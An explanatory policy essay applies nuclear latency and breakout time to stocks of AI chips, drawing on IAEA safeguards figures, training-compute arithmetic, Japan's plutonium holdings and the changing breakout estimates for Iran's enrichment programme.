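# Nuclear Latency and Breakout Time Applied to Stocks of AI Chips

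## What latency and breakout time mean, for uranium and for AI chips

A state has nuclear latency if it has the materials, plants and skills to make a nuclear weapon but has not made one. Breakout time is how long it would take, after deciding to build a weapon, to finish one or, as the term is usually and more narrowly used, to produce enough nuclear material for one. Arms-control analysts use the two ideas to judge how close a state is to a bomb and how much warning others would get. Writers on AI policy have since applied them to stocks of the specialised chips that companies use to train AI models. A government or firm with enough of those chips could in principle train a model that others consider dangerous. The questions are how long that would take, what else the owner would need, and whether anyone would notice in time to act.

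### Latency, hedging and the threshold

The main obstacle to building a first bomb is getting the material for it. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants, which today use centrifuges, raise that share to a few per cent for most power reactors and to around 90 per cent for weapons. Plutonium, the other option, forms in reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant separates it out. Both kinds of plant have civilian uses, so a state can make a lot of progress towards a bomb without breaking any rule.

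Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, count a state as latent if it has a working enrichment or reprocessing plant, whatever its intentions. By that test, 32 states have been latent at some point, while only ten have obtained weapons. Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, also consider intention. They reserve "latency" for weapon-relevant capabilities that a state accumulates unintentionally, through a civilian industry or other military work. Hedging starts when a government acquires such capabilities on purpose and then holds back from building a weapon. A threshold state has hedged as far as it can and could have at least one explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to build it. Levite and Dalton consider a state past the threshold once it has made the cores and components, even if it keeps them apart, as India and Pakistan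 did in the 1990s, because assembly would take hours or days.

Some governments may want to stay at the threshold. In *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents*, Ford (2024) calls latency a "slippery" concept but accepts that countries seem to gain some deterrent power from being so close to a weapon.

The technical test is more useful for AI chips. A data centre looks much the same whatever its owner intends. The companies with the most chips bought them for commercial reasons, but they have latency in the technical sense whether or not anyone there has thought about it.

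Breakout time is an estimate of how much longer a state would need to build a nuclear weapon. Levite and Dalton list five things a threshold state needs: nuclear material, a working warhead design, a means of delivery, military procedures and a political strategy. Analysts usually time only the first, because material is the easiest to observe and count. The one-year figure behind the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, for example, was calculated from centrifuges and uranium stocks. Levite and Dalton consider such figures partial and imprecise because they leave out the reasons a state might have for building a weapon and the time others would have to respond.

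The figure also depends on whether the state works openly or in secret. In an open breakout, a state uses its declared stocks and sites, and others soon find out. A covert project, which nuclear analysts call sneak-out, uses undeclared ones. Levite and Dalton presume that secrecy slows the work, though they doubt that anyone could rigorously estimate by how much.

### Significant quantities and timely detection

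The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that no material leaves them for weapons. It measures material against the significant quantity, the approximate amount from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out, allowing for losses in manufacture. The agency also estimates a conversion time for each form of material, which is how long a state would need to turn it into finished metal components. The table takes significant quantities and conversion times from the 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary. The detection goals come from the 2001 edition and apply to states where the agency has not ruled out undeclared material.

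| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in unirradiated compounds or mixtures | same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated reactor fuel | same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium with less than 20 per cent uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

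The conversion times assume that the state already has every plant it needs, has rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and has built and tested all the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. They also leave out transport and final assembly.

According to the 2001 glossary, detection time should correspond roughly to conversion time. That is a weak standard, because an alarm that rings as the last component is finished leaves no time to do anything about it. For a warning to be of use,

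**detection time + response time < breakout time.**

The response window is the breakout time minus the response time, and detection has to fall within it. Suppose breakout takes twelve months and other states need four to agree on a response and carry it out. The window is then eight months. An inspector who finds the evidence in month three leaves them enough time to respond, but by month ten the bomb is only two months away, which is too late for a four-month response.

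*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran 2005) applies this kind of test to the agency's own numbers. Cochran found the agency's estimate of seven to ten days to convert metal reasonable, since Los Alamos seems to have needed nine days or less for the last uranium components of the Hiroshima bomb. But the detection goal for the same metal is a month, so the inequality fails even with no time allowed for a response. Cochran also doubted that the agency's staff could get a report to their governing board in the time available. More frequent inspections would not fix this. If conversion takes a week, the response window can be restored only if the state holds less of the material or holds it in a form that takes longer to convert.

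Detection is also less certain than the inequality implies. For its material accounting, the IAEA plans for a 90 per cent chance of detection where it wants a high probability and 20 per cent where it accepts a low one. A "detection time" is therefore the time by which detection has a given chance of happening.

### Chips, training runs and weights

The AI models discussed here are very large files of numbers, called weights, that determine what a model produces from a given input. Developers train a model by showing it huge amounts of text or other data and repeatedly adjusting the weights a little so that its predictions improve. A training run is one complete job of this kind, and for the strongest models it uses many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Anyone with a copy of the trained weights and the chips to run them on can then use the model.

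AI chips are processors that carry out vast numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Each multiplication or addition is one FLOP. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, gives the usual approximation that training takes about six FLOP per model weight for each token (a word or part of a word) of training data. Two of the six are the multiplication and addition that use the weight to make a prediction. Working backwards to find how to correct the weight takes about four more.

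No chip reaches its rated speed throughout a real run, because it spends part of its time waiting for data or for other chips. Utilisation is the share of the rated speed that it achieves. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, reports 558 trillion operations a second on Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts commonly use as a unit of account. The H100 is rated at 989 trillion, so utilisation was 56 per cent. Training took about five days on 128 of these chips, which works out at roughly 3 × 10²² FLOP.

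The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The same 128 chips, running at the same speed, would need about 44 years to complete a run of that size, which is why estimates of AI breakout start with the number of chips.

Such estimates are quite uncertain because utilisation varies. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends aiming for more than 40 per cent and treats anything under 30 as a reason to look for faults. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 per cent for its main training phase on Nvidia's newer B300, or 18 per cent including restarts. A B300's rated speed is about 2.3 times an H100's, but at 21 per cent utilisation it did around 470 trillion useful operations a second, fewer than each H100 in *Deep Ignorance*. The two teams trained different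 models with different software, so these figures don't show which chip is better, but they suggest that someone who knows exactly how many chips a rival has, and nothing else, could misjudge the length of a training run by a factor of two or more.

### Carrying the terms over

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines breakout time as "the time it would take a country to develop dangerous AI capabilities" or to carry out certain other AI activities, probably in breach of an agreement or of monitoring. This definition covers secretly manufacturing chips or building a data centre. For an actor that already has chips, the relevant interval is narrower, from the decision to proceed until it has trained a model past an agreed danger line.

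For AI, the stock is the actor's chips, which analysts count in H100-equivalents. Barnett and Scher think chips are convenient to control because advanced training needs many of them, large numbers are detectable, and few companies can make them. A stock is declared if the other side or an inspector knows who owns the chips, how many there are, and where they are. Unlike uranium, which a bomb uses up, chips that have finished training one model can be used to train the next.

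For AI chips, the conversion step is the training run, plus the experiments before it and the further training that usually follows. The chips themselves don't change, so there is little to match the three to twelve months that the IAEA allows for turning low-enriched uranium into bomb components. The nearest equivalent is the time needed to house chips that are still in crates. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites about four months for the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far and twelve months for the fastest planned one of gigawatt size. An owner whose chips are already running commercial services can avoid this delay by moving them to the new training run.

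Monitors could use power consumption, chip inventories and records of chip use to detect a forbidden training run. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a large run a fairly visible industrial event, but points out that the same cluster may also serve permitted research, commercial products and military programmes. An inspector therefore has to establish what the machines are doing, which the owner may have good reasons to keep secret. Timing matters even more than it does for uranium, because a trained model is a file that can be copied to many places within a day. If a monitor discovers a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model, Daley says, the discovery is informative but too late to serve as a warning.

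Daley mentions closer inspection and the suspension of market access as responses. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which two rival countries have both paused AI development. If the country that is behind secretly resumes work, the leader responds by resuming as well. Gan's condition has the same form as the nuclear one. The delay before detection plus the delay in restarting must be shorter than the time the follower needs to catch up, provided the pause has at least that long left to run. But this response restores the race and does not remove the secret program, whereas most responses to a nuclear breakout aim to stop it.

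### Three starting points

Two actors with identical chips can have very different breakout times. Barnett and Scher treat controlling chips, securing model weights and securing "algorithmic secrets" (unpublished techniques that make training cheaper or models stronger) as separate problems. This suggests three possible starting positions for an actor.

An owner may have the chips but have never trained a model near the frontier. It then has to assemble the data, learn or invent the methods, and write software that keeps thousands of chips working together. Most of the breakout time goes into research and recruitment, which a FLOP count does not measure.

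**Chips and methods.** The owner has the chips, knows how to train a frontier model, and has the staff to do it. The IAEA similarly assumes that every plant exists and every process has been tested. Most of the breakout time is then the length of the training run, and arithmetic can give a useful estimate of that.

**Chips and weights.** The owner has a copy of a frontier model, its own or a stolen one, and can continue training it. How much training remains depends on how far the model is from the danger line. Barnett and Scher observe that if fine-tuning, a relatively small amount of extra training, could make a model dangerous, then the amount of computing that needs monitoring would be low. If the model is already past the line, no breakout time is left. The owner is then like a state that has plutonium metal in store, and the inequality is similarly hard to satisfy.

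A frontier AI model also helps with research. In Gan's model, capability research speeds up as AI improves, because AI does part of the work. A stock of partly enriched uranium shortens the remaining enrichment, but it doesn't help anyone design a better centrifuge.

### Where to draw the danger line

All of this assumes a threshold for what counts as a dangerous model, and there is no agreed definition of one. Barnett and Scher write in their glossary that people discuss various red lines for AI, but there is no international consensus on any of them. Three possible red lines come up most often.

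One is a total of training FLOP. Finke assumes an agreement that caps this total, and Daley analyses one that requires states to declare any run above a set size. A FLOP total has the advantage that a monitor can in principle check it during the run, but it measures the computing used to train a model rather than the model's abilities. Finke concedes that models would keep improving under a cap as data and algorithms got better. Daley adds that a finished model can gain new abilities from more computing at the time of use, without another training run.

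Another candidate is the automation of AI research, when models can do the work of the people who build them. Gan's period of rapid progress begins with a model that automates machine-learning engineering. This candidate is closer to what many people fear, a feedback loop too fast for anyone to respond to, but automation happens gradually, and someone would have to decide how much of it counts.

The last is substantial help with weapons that could kill very large numbers of people, especially biological ones. Setting a danger line here would require tests of how much a model adds to what a given person could do without it. Such a model might need less training than one that automates research, so the same stock of chips could have a short breakout time by this standard and a long one by the other.

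Nuclear inspectors also disagree about where to draw the line. The technical advisers who proposed the IAEA's detection goals in 1977, including the significant quantities, offered them as provisional guidelines. Cochran, citing earlier work for the Natural Resources Defense Council, argued that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about one-eighth as large. Both sides measured in kilograms, whereas the disagreement about AI is over what to measure. The two capability standards are also hard to apply in practice, because nobody can test a model for an ability before training has produced it. An inspector who wants warning during the training run therefore has to use FLOP as a proxy, although it tracks the danger only loosely.

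## Japan: able to build a bomb and choosing not to

Japan holds more separated plutonium (plutonium extracted from spent reactor fuel) than any other state without nuclear weapons. It has had enough for many bombs for decades and has built none. It also publishes its holdings to the kilogram, so it is a good case for studying how much outsiders can infer from a stock about its owner's plans.

### Plutonium, plants and rockets

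Japan owned about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2025, according to *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (Cabinet Office, 2026). About 9.9 tonnes were in Japan, or about 1,240 of the IAEA's "significant quantities" of 8 kg each. The rest was in Britain (21.7 tonnes) and France (12.8 tonnes), where Japanese power companies had sent spent fuel for reprocessing. That plutonium would be of little use in a breakout, because Britain and France would be unlikely to ship it to a country they suspected of building a bomb. About 201 tonnes more were still in spent fuel, and Japan would have to reprocess the fuel to separate the plutonium before using it in a bomb.

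Most of the domestic stock is plutonium mixed with uranium oxide, as powder or finished reactor fuel. The IAEA puts the conversion time for this form at one to three weeks, but it assumes that certain preparations have already been made, and there is no public evidence that Japan has made them.

A reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, in the north of Japan's main island, could add a great deal to the stock if it opens. Construction began in 1993 and was supposed to take four years, but the owner, Japan Nuclear Fuel, has postponed completion 27 times, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). The deadline is now the end of March 2027, and the local governor has said that the plant "will definitely be delayed" again. Under the company's current plan, summarised in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for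 Rokkasho* (2026), the plant would separate its first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium between October 2027 and March 2028. By the 2030 fiscal year it would separate 3.2 tonnes a year, or about 400 significant quantities. The neighbouring plant meant to turn this plutonium into reactor fuel is not due to produce any until that year, so the first few tonnes would be added to the stock.

Japan also has a space programme and experienced nuclear engineers. Since the 1990s it has launched satellites on large solid-fuel rockets, first the M-V and later the Epsilon. Solid fuel suits missiles because an army can store them ready to fire. In 2010 and 2020, capsules from Japan's two Hayabusa asteroid probes re-entered the atmosphere intact, as a warhead must. To serve as a missile, a satellite launcher would still need military guidance and a warhead small enough to carry.

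All of Japan's nuclear material is open to IAEA inspection. Japan has also accepted the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to look for undeclared activities. For 2025 the agency found no sign of diverted material or undeclared activities. The accounts are quite precise. At the reprocessing plants, measured plutonium was 3.2 kg less than the recorded amount, out of nearly 3.8 tonnes. Japan's Cabinet Office says such gaps can come from measurement error or from powder and liquid sticking to equipment.

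### From a long weekend to five years

Published estimates of how long Japan would need to build a bomb range from a few days to five years. Gary Sick, a former White House official, said in 2007 that experts had told him Japan could build one "sort of, over a long weekend". Acton reported this in *Japan a "long weekend" from the Bomb* (2007) but clearly doubted the experts. The usual figure is about six months, which *How long would it take Japan?* (2006), on the arms-control blog Arms Control Wonk, calls common wisdom. A senior Japanese lawmaker gave the same figure in Reuters' *Trump shock spurs Japan to think about the unthinkable* (2025), and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why U.S. Allies in Asia Are Chasing Nuclear Energy* reports that experts expect a few months.

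The longest estimate comes from an internal government study that the newspaper Sankei Shimbun described in December 2006. The study concluded that a prototype warhead would take at least three to five years and cost 200 to 300 billion yen. The government denied that it existed.

Much of this gap comes from assumptions about the material. According to Reuters' *Nuclear warhead would take Japan 3-5 yrs* (2006), the study concluded that Japan's existing fuel was unsuitable for weapons. Arms Control Wonk's *The Sankei Article on Japanese Nukes* (2006) reproduces the study's main points: expanding Japan's enrichment plant was unrealistic, reprocessing ordinary power-reactor fuel would not work, and the quickest route was to extract plutonium from a graphite-moderated reactor. Japan would have had to build that reactor and a way to reprocess its fuel, which presumably accounts for much of the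 three to five years. Anyone who says six months must be assuming the bomb would use plutonium Japan already has.

Specialists disagree about how well that would work. Fuel stays for years in a power reactor, where more of its plutonium gradually turns into isotopes that give off heat and stray neutrons. A stray neutron can start the chain reaction before the explosives have fully compressed the core, which makes the explosion smaller. Weapon-grade plutonium is at least about 93 per cent plutonium-239, while plutonium-239 and plutonium-241 together make up only 67 per cent of Japan's domestic stock. The Nautilus Institute's *Can Japan Go Nuclear in Months* quotes Matake Kamiya, a scholar of Japan's nuclear policy, who accepts that small-scale production from such material may be possible but says most experts consider the process extremely dangerous. However, in 1962 the United States successfully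 tested a device containing plutonium that it later described as reactor-grade, and the IAEA applies its 8 kg figure to plutonium of almost any grade. Japan could therefore probably build a nuclear explosive much sooner than a weapon its armed forces would rely on.

The estimates also refer to different weapons. The leaked study was about a miniaturised warhead. In the 2025 Reuters report, the defence analyst Jennifer Kavanagh estimated that a device small enough to fit on a missile would take a couple of years. An older British defence report said Japan had the plutonium, electronic triggers and expertise to build a bomb very quickly. Arms Control Wonk (2006) points out that the three-to-five-year estimate also depended on the use of spent reactor fuel and the means of delivery. Japan has ratified the treaty banning nuclear tests and has no obvious place to hold one. This matters more for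 a small, light design, which is harder to trust untested than a large, heavy one.

Estimates measured in months also leave out politics. Japan's Atomic Energy Basic Act limits nuclear energy to peaceful uses, and a state leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) must give three months' notice. To break out openly and legally, the government would have to change the law in full view of parliament, the public and neighbouring states. A covert project would avoid that delay but would have to get plutonium past resident inspectors or make it somewhere they did not know about.

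### The three principles in 2026

Prime Minister Eisaku Sato told parliament in 1967 that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country. Japan would rely on American nuclear weapons for deterrence. Kommersant's *Беспринципная политика* (2026) notes that parliament endorsed these three principles in a 1971 resolution but never made them law. The government can therefore change them more easily than it can change the Basic Act or leave the NPT.

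Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister in October 2025, had long wanted to revise the third principle. That December an official who advises her on security gave the personal opinion that Japan should have nuclear weapons. In July 2026 the defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, called nuclear weapons a topic "we cannot avoid" (Johnson, *Japan ‘cannot avoid’ nuclear weapons debate, defense chief Koizumi says*, 2026). Takaichi told parliament in October that the government still upheld the principles but that there was "still room for discussion" about how new security documents would word them (Xinhua, *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles*, 2026).

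By November the government was considering a plan to keep the three principles but allow nuclear weapons into Japan in an emergency, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026). The plan is modeled on a 2010 statement by Katsuya Okada, then foreign minister, that a government might one day have to let an American ship carrying nuclear weapons call at a Japanese port. Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026) reported that the government was also thinking of removing a mention of the principles from its rules on arms exports. In early December the government still planned to finish the security documents by the end of the year.

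Most Japanese oppose changing the three non-nuclear principles, although the majority varies from poll to poll. An Asahi Shimbun survey in April found 75 per cent for keeping the principles and 21 per cent for revising them. Japan Today's *76% in Japan support upholding 3 nonnuclear principles* gives a similar figure from another newspaper. Sputnik's *民调：多数日本民众支持坚持“无核三原则”* (2026) reports a July NHK poll that found 59 per cent for keeping them and 33 per cent for revising them.

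The emergency exception concerns American weapons and would not bring Japan technically closer to building its own bomb. But it might be a sign of what the government would be prepared to consider later. The lawmaker who told Reuters a bomb would take six months also said Japan should consider building one if trust in American protection broke down.

### Does latency deter, provoke or lead to weapons?

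*Almost Nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) presents a dataset of the world's enrichment and reprocessing plants from 1939 to 2012. It counts 31 latent states, close to Whitlark and Mehta's 32, and ten of them went on to build weapons. That proportion overstates how often latency leads to weapons, because some of the ten, including the United States and the Soviet Union, decided to build a bomb before they had any such plant and developed the capability as a result.

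The same study found that latent states were less likely to be the targets of militarised disputes, in which one government threatens or uses force against another, possibly because an attacker has to consider whether the victim would respond by building a bomb. Mehta and Whitlark, in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), were more sceptical of latency's benefits and gave more weight to its costs. The matter is hard to settle with statistics because states with enrichment plants also tend to be richer and better armed, and many have powerful allies. Any of these advantages could deter an attacker.

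Latency can also attract an attack. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, before either had started up. The danger seems greatest while a hostile state is still building its plants, when an attack can set it back by years. Fuhrmann's later book, *Influence Without Arms* (2024), concludes that latency can strengthen deterrence and give a state influence, but can also set off conflicts and arms races.

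Volpe's *Leveraging Latency* (2023) examines latency as a bargaining tool. A state that wants concessions in return for not building a bomb must make believable both a threat to build one if it gets nothing and a promise to hold back if it gets what it wants. A state with hardly any nuclear capability cannot make the threat convincing, while one with a very large capability has trouble with the promise because it could go back on the deal so quickly. Volpe argues that the best bargaining position is between these extremes, around the point where a state becomes able to produce bomb material, and that more latency beyond that point can reduce its leverage.

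Levite's *Never Say Never Again* (2002) used Japan as the leading example of hedging. A 1969 planning paper from Japan's foreign ministry gives that reading some support. It recommended going without nuclear weapons for the time being while keeping the economic and technical potential to make them.

### A stock without a decision

The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, attributed the risk of a plutonium build-up mainly to domestic politics rather than to a deliberate policy of accumulation. Power companies have promised the districts around their reactors that they will take spent fuel away, and Rokkasho is one of the places it is supposed to go. In *使用済燃料対策ロードマップの進捗状況に関する福井県へのご報告* (2026), a progress report, Kansai Electric Power assured Fukui prefecture, where it has its reactors, that work on removing the fuel is on course and that Rokkasho's completion date has not changed. Abandoning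 the plant would reopen these arrangements, so even a government with no interest in a bomb would have strong reasons to finish it.

Hedging and domestic politics may both have played a part. The stock figures would look the same either way, so they cannot settle the question. During 2025 the plutonium in Japan rose by about 15 per cent, from 8.6 to 9.9 tonnes, an increase of some 160 significant quantities, because French-made fuel was delivered for two power reactors at Takahama. In the same year Takaichi took office and an adviser spoke in favour of a Japanese bomb, so someone who did not know about the delivery might wrongly connect the increase to these events.

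Chip counts have the same weakness. A company that doubles its stock of AI chips to serve more customers also roughly halves the time it would need for a training run of a given size. An outsider can use the count to estimate how long the run would take once the company decided to do it, but the count provides very little evidence about whether the company will decide to.

Neither Japan's restraint nor the record of the 21 latent states that never built weapons is a good basis for predicting how owners of AI chips will behave. Japan has held back under American protection, which removes much of its reason to want a bomb, and under inspections that would probably expose an attempt to build one. No company or government holding AI chips has an equivalent of either. The measurement problem remains, and it is more serious without inspectors. The IAEA can report that Japan's plutonium stayed in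 peaceful use last year, but an outsider who knows only how many chips a company owns cannot tell how they were used.

The American guarantee that protects Japan is also less secure than it was. Many important American allies now doubt it, according to the editor's note to Montgomery and Yoshihara (2026), in *Tokyo's Nuclear Dilemma*. If Japan lost confidence in the guarantee, its motives could change within months, even if its plutonium stayed where it was.

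Besides alliances and inspections, Japan and an AI company differ in their commercial incentives. Japan's power companies want plutonium for fuel and would gain no business from a bomb, whereas an AI company's business is training stronger models. A training run that crosses an agreed danger line may differ from last year's permitted run only in size, and the company would have commercial reasons to start it even if nobody there intended harm. Japan can leave its plutonium in storage at little cost, but a company that forgoes a larger run may lose customers to a competitor that goes ahead.

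## Iran: breakout time as a negotiated number

The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's centrifuges and uranium so that the country would need about a year to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months. This breakout time fell after the United States left the deal in 2018. Since June 2025, nobody outside Iran has been able to calculate it with any confidence, because inspectors have had no access to Iran's most enriched uranium.

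### How to calculate a breakout time

Iran enriches uranium by spinning a gas, uranium hexafluoride, in centrifuges. The heavier uranium-238 moves outwards, which leaves the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. A single centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so engineers link many in a cascade, where each stage passes richer gas to the next. They measure this work in separative work units (SWU), which account for both the amount of uranium and how far the machines have separated it. Breakout time is the work still needed for one bomb divided by the work the available centrifuges can do in a year.

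Enrichment splits a quantity of feed (F) into product (P), which is richer in uranium-235, and leftover tails (T), which are poorer. With the masses in kilograms,

**SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)**

where p, t and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each, and V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x)). V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture gets purer in either direction.

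Goldston, in *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, provides the numbers for a worked example. Goldston, a Princeton physicist, starts from Iran's stock of 60 per cent uranium and uses IAEA data to estimate that one cascade of 175 IR-6 centrifuges, an advanced model, does 912 SWU a year. Suppose Iran stops when the tails are down to 20 per cent uranium-235, an assumption that reproduces Goldston's totals:

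1. At 90 per cent enrichment, a significant quantity (25 kg of uranium-235) means 27.8 kg of uranium.
2. The cascade needs 27.8 × (0.9 − 0.2) / (0.6 − 0.2) = 48.6 kg of feed, and leaves 20.8 kg of tails.
3. V is 1.758 for the product, 0.832 for the tails and 0.081 for the feed, so the work is 48.8 + 17.3 − 3.9 = 62.2 SWU.
4. At 912 SWU a year, or about 2.5 a day, the cascade takes 25 days.

Four such cascades would take about six days. These times don't include reconnecting the centrifuges for a higher enrichment level or any delays from breakdowns.

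Starting from natural uranium would take far longer. In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, puts the enrichment work for one bomb at about 5,000 SWU, which would take the same cascade five and a half years.

The difference is so large because most of the work goes into removing uranium-238. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of it for every atom of uranium-235. That ratio falls to four at 20 per cent enrichment, two-thirds at 60 per cent and one-ninth at 90 per cent, so more than 99 per cent of the uranium-238 has been removed by the time uranium reaches 60 per cent. There is also much less gas to process. One bomb requires 49 kg of feed at 60 per cent, compared with roughly six tonnes of natural uranium. Goldston estimates that Iran had put about 55,330 SWU into its 60 per cent stock and needed only 564 more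 to bring all of it to weapon grade, so 99 per cent of the work was done.

A calculation for AI chips has the same form, with FLOP in place of separative work and chips in place of centrifuges. A partly trained model would correspond to the enriched stock.

### Setting the limits to give a year

Negotiators could lengthen Iran's breakout time by cutting its number of centrifuges, its stock of partly enriched uranium, or both. Heinonen's estimates, from shortly before the framework agreement of April 2015, show how much each cut would help. Iran then had about 9,000 first-generation IR-1 centrifuges running and another 9,000 idle. The table assumes that each centrifuge can do 1 SWU a year.

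| IR-1 centrifuges in use | From natural uranium | Using the stock of 3.5 per cent uranium |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 6–7 months | 3 months |
| About 18,000 | About 3 months | 4–6 weeks |
| 6,500, as then proposed | About 9 months | 7–8 months, with the stock cut to 500 kg |

The target came before the limits. The Obama administration had set one year as its goal for the talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran, P5+1 Agree on Framework Deal*. A US statement reproduced by USIP, the United States Institute of Peace, describes how experts from the Department of Energy and its laboratories evaluated technical proposals throughout the negotiations. The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* sets out the resulting limits:

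| | Before | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges | About 19,000 | 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium | 10 years |
| Stock of low-enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Enrichment level | Up to 20 per cent until the interim deal of 2013 | 3.67 per cent | 15 years |
| Fordow, an underground enrichment plant | Enriching uranium | No enrichment and no fissile material | 15 years |

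All the remaining centrifuges had to be IR-1s, and the 1,000 installed IR-2Ms, a more powerful model, had to go into storage under IAEA monitoring. At 1 SWU a year each, 5,060 IR-1s would take just under a year to do the 5,000 SWU needed to make a bomb from natural uranium. Starting from the permitted stock of enriched uranium would save roughly two months, so the official estimate was presumably based on somewhat lower output or some time lost in rearranging the cascades. The machines had averaged between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year, and at 0.75 the same plant would need about 16 months with natural uranium.

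The limits worked together to lengthen breakout time. Even with only 5,060 centrifuges, Iran would have had a large head start if it had kept its old stock of enriched uranium. Shrinking the stock but leaving 19,000 centrifuges in place would have delayed Iran by only a few months. The cap on enrichment stopped Iran from accumulating a small stock that was nearly weapon-grade.

A year was meant to cover both detection and a response. Heinonen thought inspectors would notice an open violation within two weeks at worst, and the IAEA's board would need another week or two to act. If Iran tried to hide the violation, inspectors would depend on environmental samples, which are traces of material collected at the plants. The first results would take at least two months, and confirmation at least another month. Heinonen estimated that other states would then have only three or four months to act,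 and thought Iran could use up some of that time by disputing whether it had broken the agreement.

This way of negotiating, from a target time back to physical limits, is also the model for a proposal to pause AI development.

### From a year to less than two weeks

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018. Iran kept to the limits for another year, and in January 2019 the US director of national intelligence still estimated breakout time at about a year. Iran then began to exceed the limits step by step. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) says Iran told the IAEA about each step in advance and offered to reverse it in return for sanctions relief. By June 2020 Iran had 1,088 kg of low-enriched uranium, and the Association estimated breakout time at three to six months. Albright and Burkhard,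 in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, had calculated 3.8 months for February 2020, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6.

In February 2021 the IAEA lost its ability to monitor Iran's manufacture of centrifuges, and in April Iran began to enrich uranium to 60 per cent. By June 2022 it had enough of this material for Albright and Burkhard (2022) to put its breakout time at zero in *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero*. Their employer, an American think tank called the Institute for Science and International Security, published an estimate of 12 days in September 2023, though Iran had not become slower. Albright and Burkhard had chosen zero because they thought Iran could make an explosive directly from 60 per cent uranium, while the 12 days were for enriching 40 kg of it to weapon grade in three or four cascades. The Algemeiner's *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days*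 (2023) quotes the Institute's warning that the IAEA might have difficulty detecting this enrichment promptly.

More and better centrifuges explain only part of the fall in Iran's breakout time. The Cipher Brief's *Analysis of Sept 2022 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2022) estimates Iran's operating capacity at about 16,600 SWU a year, more than three times what the deal had allowed. At that capacity, Iran would need over three and a half months to enrich enough natural uranium for one bomb. Starting from 60 per cent enriched uranium, and with every centrifuge switched to the task, it would theoretically need less than two days. The stock of enriched uranium had become much more important than the centrifuges, so removing centrifuges alone would no longer have restored a one-year breakout time.

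### The strikes of 2025 and the war of 2026

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States soon joined in. Over 12 days they destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be operating, which were the main plant and a smaller pilot plant at Natanz and the plant at Fordow. *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) reports that both governments argued Iran was getting too close to being able to produce a weapon. The IAEA said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme. It estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent when the bombing started.

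Iran had told the agency about a fourth plant, the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant, the day before. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June but had to cancel. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan that was among the targets, but nobody has confirmed the location.

By November 2025 inspectors had returned to many sites that the bombing had not affected, Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told its board (IAEA 2025). They did not get back into the damaged ones. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The attack led to a much longer war in which nuclear sites were among the targets, according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News). In October Vice President JD Vance was still demanding a "meaningful" reduction in enrichment capacity as a condition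 for ending the war.

Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes the IAEA's confidential report of 13 November. Iran had not let inspectors into any of the sites bombed in 2025, or into the enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA did not know exactly where that plant was, what state it was in or whether it contained nuclear material.

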